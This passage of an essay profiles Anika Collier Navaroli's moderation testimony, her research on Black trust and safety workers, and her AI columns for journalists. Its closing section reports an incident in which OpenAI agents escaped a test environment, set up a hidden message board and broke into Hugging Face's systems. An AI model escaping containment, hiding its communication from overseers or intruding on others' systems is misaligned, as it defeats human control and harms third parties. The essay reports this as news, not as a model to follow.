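Navaroli's second argument was that a few people at a few companies have too much power over public speech. Her example was the instruction to prevent World War Three on Twitter. She told Mfume that her team responded by writing internal guidance on how to apply the rules to discussion of foreign policy. Unelected employees were thus deciding how Twitter users could discuss a possible war.

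There were also "far too few" moderators, she said, and companies were asking them to do the impossible.

Her point about concentrated power was the only part of her testimony that a Republican openly endorsed. Nick Langworthy told her, "I think you are right," then applied it to the other three witnesses, whom he accused of playing God with an election. Roth made a similar point about the future of social media, saying that no one should make these decisions behind closed doors or on a personal whim.

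The argument also raises a problem for Navaroli's own policy. Her team had drafted the coded incitement rules without publishing them, and only its members could apply them. She might reply, probably correctly, that a small group of specialists reading tweets in context was better than executives overruling them for political reasons. But users would still have had no way to know the rules or check how the team applied them.

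Congress also could not easily solve the problem by requiring companies to remove such posts. Navaroli compared her daily decisions to judging whether someone was yelling "fire" in a crowded theater, a phrase from a 1919 Supreme Court opinion. Under the stricter modern test, the government may punish incitement only when the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, called this the Brandenburg principle, after a 1969 case. Many tweets about being "locked and loaded" would not meet that test. Twitter could remove them because it was a private company, and Raskin relied on the same freedom when he defended its right to block the Post.

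Members suggested very different remedies. Gosar wanted users to filter lawful speech for themselves, while the Democrat Cori Bush called for public ownership of platforms. Navaroli told Raskin that it was too early for solutions "because we do not know how these companies work." She first asked for legal or other protection for insiders, so that more of them would explain how the companies operate.

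The hearing gave some support to that request. Roth testified that Musk had shared a false allegation that Roth condoned pedophilia, which led to a wave of threats against him. He had to sell his home after a newspaper published where he lived. He said people had also doxxed much more junior employees, some as far away as Manila, and threatened their families. Later, Representative Clay Higgins told the witnesses that this was the investigation part and "later comes the arrest part." Mfume warned that members were getting close to witness intimidation, but Comer denied that anyone had threatened a witness.

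Navaroli received threats too. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, supported her. She won the Ridenhour Truth-Telling Prize, which some sources date to 2022 and others to 2023. 2023 seems more likely, since she was anonymous until late September 2022.

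## Fellowships, research and teaching since 2022

Navaroli was working full time at Twitch when she began a research fellowship at Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab. She was a 2022–23 practitioner fellow in a program on technology and racial equity, though the interviewer for UNC School of Law described her as researching there by January 2022, which does not quite fit those dates. The congressional subpoena kept interrupting her fellowship. She told Stanford PACS that she sometimes missed meetings, could not explain why, and felt like "the worst fellow ever."

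Navaroli had noticed that the growing literature on content moderation ignored Black people inside trust and safety departments. In the working paper *The Distinct Impacts of Content Moderation*, Khine and Navaroli (2022) set out to learn how regulating hate speech affects the Black people who do it, and hoped to expose gaps in how companies enforced their hate speech rules. The article Navaroli published a year later is mostly about the workplace.

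### "Black in Moderation"

Navaroli's article *Black in Moderation* (2023), in Columbia Journalism Review, draws on interviews with six Black Americans who had worked in trust and safety. Together they had worked at 12 companies, including Google, Twitter, Meta, and financial and education start-ups. Some had built training courses and others had led policy teams. Navaroli gave them pseudonyms and referred to each of them as "they."

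Navaroli did the interviews in 2022, in the short time between her two depositions to the January 6 Select Committee. Some interviewees later withdrew. By then the Twitter Files had exposed her name, picture and old Slack messages, and technology companies were laying off trust and safety staff in large numbers. She does not report how many withdrew or how she found her interviewees.

Navaroli asked her interviewees whether their employers had prepared them for what they would see, how the work had affected them, and what they would tell their former selves or another Black person considering the job. Several told her things they had never told anyone because, they said, no one had ever asked.

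Most of the six said their problems started with hiring. They described companies hiring Black recruits at a lower level than their education and experience deserved, and paying them less. Avery (all the names are pseudonyms) countered a low salary offer and ended up with the amount the company had first offered someone who was not Black. Interviewees also saw few Black leaders in trust and safety, although all their employers advertised a commitment to diversity.

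They knew they would probably see disturbing material, but most did not know how extreme it would be or how often they would see it. Kai had heard only that some of it would be "gnarly." Kai would still have taken the job, but wanted the chance to give proper consent.

Some of the racism came from inside the office. Colleagues said slurs in full when they discussed posts, and Frankie had asked them not to tag Black colleagues when they used the N-word. At Frankie's new job, a colleague posted a photograph of the team on the company's service, and someone used the N-word about Frankie in a comment. The colleague responded that "it could be worse."

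Navaroli coined the term "Compelled Identity Labor" to describe how trust and safety departments treat an employee from a marginalized group as the representative of everyone online who shares that identity. None of the six considered themselves experts on race, but colleagues treated them all as experts on anti-Black speech. Managers asked several of them whether the N-word ending in "a" should count the same as the one ending in "er." When a white colleague called the Confederate flag reclaimed, Kai had to argue that it was a hate symbol.

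Navaroli got the idea from *Behind the Screen*, Sarah T. Roberts's book on commercial moderators. In it, one moderator guessed that a company's rules on the Middle East reflected a single employee's passion for the subject. That made Navaroli think of her Palestinian colleagues, who had been pushed into deciding questions about a conflict that was personal to them.

The psychological effects were severe. Frankie woke up seeing images, reacted to loud noises, cried more and lost 30 pounds. Carter lost confidence, and Avery became warier of other people. Kai gave up work that involved ruling directly on large amounts of hate speech, and said "I'll never be the same." Navaroli told Stanford PACS that her interviewees seemed to be describing post-traumatic stress disorder, but said she was not a doctor and could not diagnose anyone.

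Even so, none of them regretted taking the job or would discourage other Black people from doing the same. Navaroli told UNC School of Law that they encouraged others to come "eagerly," but in the article she calls their advice "measured and cautious." The article's description fits the quotations better. Carter, for instance, told newcomers to go for it but not to stay too long.

Navaroli made four recommendations:

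- Companies should hire outside auditors to look for disparities in pay and job level, then give the affected employees back pay and stock options.
- They should tell applicants exactly what material the job involves, let employees list the kinds they prefer not to review, and discourage uncensored slurs at work.
- They should hire specialists in race, ethnicity and national origin, and provide more psychological support.
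- They should build more diverse teams and leadership, partly by tying executives' pay to diversity goals.

The audits would also supply evidence that the interviews cannot. Avery's salary story is specific, but establishing discrimination would require knowing the two employees' experience, job levels and hiring dates. Navaroli also advises employees who see discrimination to talk to their company's employment lawyers, which is risky because those lawyers represent the company.

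The third recommendation addresses a conflict in the findings. The interviewees resented having to speak for all Black users, but they also thought it important to be present when decisions were made. Navaroli shares both views, and told Stanford PACS that without such employees "they're not thinking about us." A specialist who chose this work and was paid for it would relieve other employees without leaving it to people who know nothing about the subject.

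Navaroli states that six people are not a representative sample and calls the work a first inquiry. She interviewed only Black workers, so even a larger sample of them could not show that moderation harms them more than it harms their colleagues. The word "distinct" in the working paper's title implies that it does. Nightmares and weight loss could come from graphic material that would hurt anyone. The slurs and the identity labor are stronger evidence of a distinct harm, since white colleagues would rarely face either in the same form.

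Her own history both helped and hurt the research. People trusted her with stories they had kept to themselves, and she knew what to ask. But she had applied for the fellowship to write about things she already "knew" were happening, which makes it easier to find them. She had night terrors while working through the interviews, and because racism at work is hard to prove, she at times questioned her findings. After publication, Black trust and safety workers she did not know told her they had experienced the same thing, and she concluded that the problem was "omnipresent." Their messages make it less likely that her six interviewees were unusual, but people who recognize themselves in an article are also the most likely to write to its author.

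She does not plan to continue the research, because it puts her in "a sort of trauma cycle." She has asked others to take it up.

### From the Tow Center to the Newmark Center

By the time the article appeared, Navaroli had moved to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research center at Columbia Journalism School. Columbia announced her senior fellowship in August 2023, in *Twitter whistleblower and technology expert Anika Collier Navaroli* (2023). She was to bring new ideas to public debates about social media, free expression and democracy before the 2024 elections. An editor at the center persuaded her to add the recommendations to "Black in Moderation." In February 2024 she shared her experience at a panel held by the center and The Signals Network on how journalists can better support technology whistleblowers who are their sources. The same year she appeared as an expert in *Hacking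 Hate*, a documentary about online extremism that won a prize at the Tribeca festival.

In 2024–25 she was also the McGurn Senior Fellow for Media Integrity at the University of Florida, where she had studied as an undergraduate. According to Columbia Journalism School, she developed a technology policy curriculum there and tried it out in workshops. This fellowship probably overlapped with her Tow Center fellowship, which Columbia described as her most recent post when it announced her appointment as assistant professor of professional practice on July 17, 2025.

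Navaroli spent part of 2025 making a podcast as a fellow at Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy that had chosen nine fellows from more than 800 applicants. She interviewed researchers, reporters, artists and people who had worked in trust and safety. In *Through to Thriving*, Navaroli and Hendrix (2025) looked back over the series in its tenth and last episode. Navaroli had felt that American policy debates were stuck and wanted to hear what kind of technology people would like to have. She also kept asking her guests how they felt, a question that Hendrix, the publication's editor, admitted he seldom asked.

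In that episode she announced a new course for the following semester, on content policy at a technology company. She said she was grateful that the president's posts were no longer her job, and that her work now was to tell students "here's how we messed up" and hope they would do better.

On January 1, 2026, Navaroli became director of the Craig Newmark Center for Journalism Ethics and Security, succeeding Margaret Sullivan, its interim director for two years. The center began in 2022 with a $10 million endowment from the philanthropy of craigslist founder Craig Newmark, according to Columbia's *Anika Collier Navaroli, ‘13 M.S., Named Director of the Craig Newmark Center* (2026). It works on ethical reporting, cybersecurity for news organizations and the physical safety of journalists. It also supports the required Master of Science curriculum so that students learn to handle ethical and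 security problems in a newsroom.

### Whose expression and whose safety

Navaroli objects to "balancing" free expression against safety without asking whose expression and whose safety are at stake. She told UNC School of Law that people are entitled to both, and she includes psychological as well as physical safety.

At Twitter, Navaroli pushed to verify scholars. Around 2020, during a public fight over critical race theory, Twitter had verified the television host Tucker Carlson but not Kimberlé Crenshaw, a leading scholar of that theory. Navaroli thought verification affected who shaped the debate. She modeled her effort on Twitter's verification of many doctors during the pandemic to counter bad information. She also started a series in which Twitter paid academics to present their research about the platform.

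None of this involved removing anyone's posts, which makes it the easiest version of her approach to defend. But it could still mislead users, who might reasonably have taken the check mark as proof of identity without knowing that an employee was also using it to shift a debate.

Decisions to remove posts are more difficult. The best-known objection to speech rules of this kind predates social media. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the US Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on symbols, such as burning crosses, that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, religion or gender. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the city could not let one side of a debate "fight freestyle" while making the other follow boxing rules. The defendant was accused of burning a cross in a Black family's yard, and Scalia noted that the city had other laws against such conduct.

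The decision binds only governments, but the concern behind it also applies to companies. Navaroli's approach requires someone to decide which speakers have power, and the answer can vary by country or dispute. At a platform, the person deciding would be one of the few unelected people whose influence over speech she has criticized.

Navaroli's best reply is that a rule can look neutral and still favor one side, depending on who applies it. She told Stanford PACS that before January 6 Twitter's executives did not believe political violence could happen in America. Her answer was, "There's always been political violence in America, just not towards you." In the Vox podcast series *Land of the Giants*, former executives suggested that people who tweeted "locked and loaded" might have meant a glass of whiskey. Navaroli said she would have left such tweets up, and that she wanted to remove tweets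 from people announcing that they were ready to overthrow the government at the Capitol on January 6.

That example is too convenient, because her team wrote most of its draft in early November, before Trump had called anyone to Washington for January 6, and some of the tweets the team had collected were much vaguer. But she is right that the draft allowed for innocent uses.

Navaroli herself relied on neutrality when she defended the right to protest against pandemic restrictions. Her questions may therefore work best as a check on a proposed rule. Policy staff could ask which users the rule would silence and which it would leave unprotected, then rewrite it while giving every group the same rights.

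She has called for regulation of social media companies, and argues that regulators must first learn from front-line moderators how the companies operate. She thinks researchers have talked far too little to the people who write and enforce the rules. Vaishnavi J, a guest on her podcast, similarly said that most of the expertise is inside private companies, while governments and civil society are supposed to act as a check on them. Navaroli said advocates tend to keep their distance from industry staff, and that she felt this when she moved from advocacy to a technology company.

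Navaroli argues that her old job should not exist because it is very powerful and, she says, close to impossible, since staff must decide where to draw the line on speech during a working day full of political violence and global crises. In the UNC School of Law interview, she did not propose a particular law or say who would make the hardest decisions if the job did not exist.

But she also wants the people who do this work to get more recognition and resources, and she now teaches students how to do it. These views are consistent if her objection is to a private employee having the final say. But courts would be far too slow to rule on most posts, and a government office that decided which lawful posts to remove would raise the First Amendment problems she studied. So her claim is more convincing as a criticism of the present system than as a plan to replace it.

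### "Ask Anika" and artificial intelligence

Navaroli now writes about AI mainly for journalists. Her technology advice column, Ask Anika, began in Columbia Journalism Review on June 18, 2026 with *Should AI Write My Headline?* She thought headlines might be the one solid use for chatbots, because the underlying models have been trained on practically every headline ever published. But she warned journalists that pasting in unpublished work raises questions about what happens to their intellectual property and exposes them to new legal and security risks. She argued that people outside an AI company have "no idea" what happens to a draft after they press enter. That is a little strong, since companies publish terms on how they use customers' data, but reporters can't easily check that a company follows them.

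On July 23, in *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, she called for a "more radical approach" to disclosure and described her own habits. She had half remembered that a technology journalist had trained a model on their own blog. Google's AI Overview matched her memory, but Google's Gemini could not provide a source when she asked, so she cut the claim. She said she would never ask AI to generate a column, but she uses ChatGPT as a thesaurus, for example to find "a word for negligence that starts with an M."

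In a 2024 opinion piece, *AI Can’t Anthropomorphize Its Way to Empathy*, Navaroli wrote that she had at first refused to try generative AI. She changed her mind when a friend suggested it for a proposal, and it was so good at shortening text and suggesting a title that she began recommending it for limited purposes.

The September 3 column, *Should I Throw My Laptop into the Sea?* (2026), answered a reader who asked what relationship a journalist should have with AI. Navaroli wrote that journalists can decide for themselves and can choose not to use it. She drew on the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a guest on her podcast, who argues that technology has no natural progression and that its direction depends on whose ideas get funded. Navaroli also listed products that failed despite grand predictions, such as Google Glass and the Metaverse.

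Those failures show that companies can be wrong about the future, but they are weak evidence about AI, which some newsrooms already require their staff to use. Refusing is not simply a personal choice for journalists in those newsrooms. Her better example is employees who organized against these requirements and in some cases forced executives to back down.

In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, her column of October 22, she discussed a warning from the Associated Press against describing AI as if it were human. The background was an incident in July when, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, set up a hidden message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many news stories described AI agents as "going rogue."

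Navaroli compared the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password because it followed the same pattern as one from an earlier vacation. She wrote that nobody would say the child had escaped containment, and that this was "just a child with good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation." She argued that when journalists repeat companies' humanlike language, they help hide the responsibility of the people who designed the systems. The Associated Press advises journalists to explain instead what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

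That is good advice for reporting the July incident. A journalist can write that agents OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems, which keeps OpenAI in the story. The comparison with the child works less well, because motivation is one of the human traits at issue and guessing a Wi-Fi password is much less serious than hacking a company. Navaroli also calls chatbots "autocomplete machines," which gives readers little idea of what these agents did. Avoiding "rogue" makes it clearer who was responsible, but a reporter still has to explain that the agents did something dangerous.
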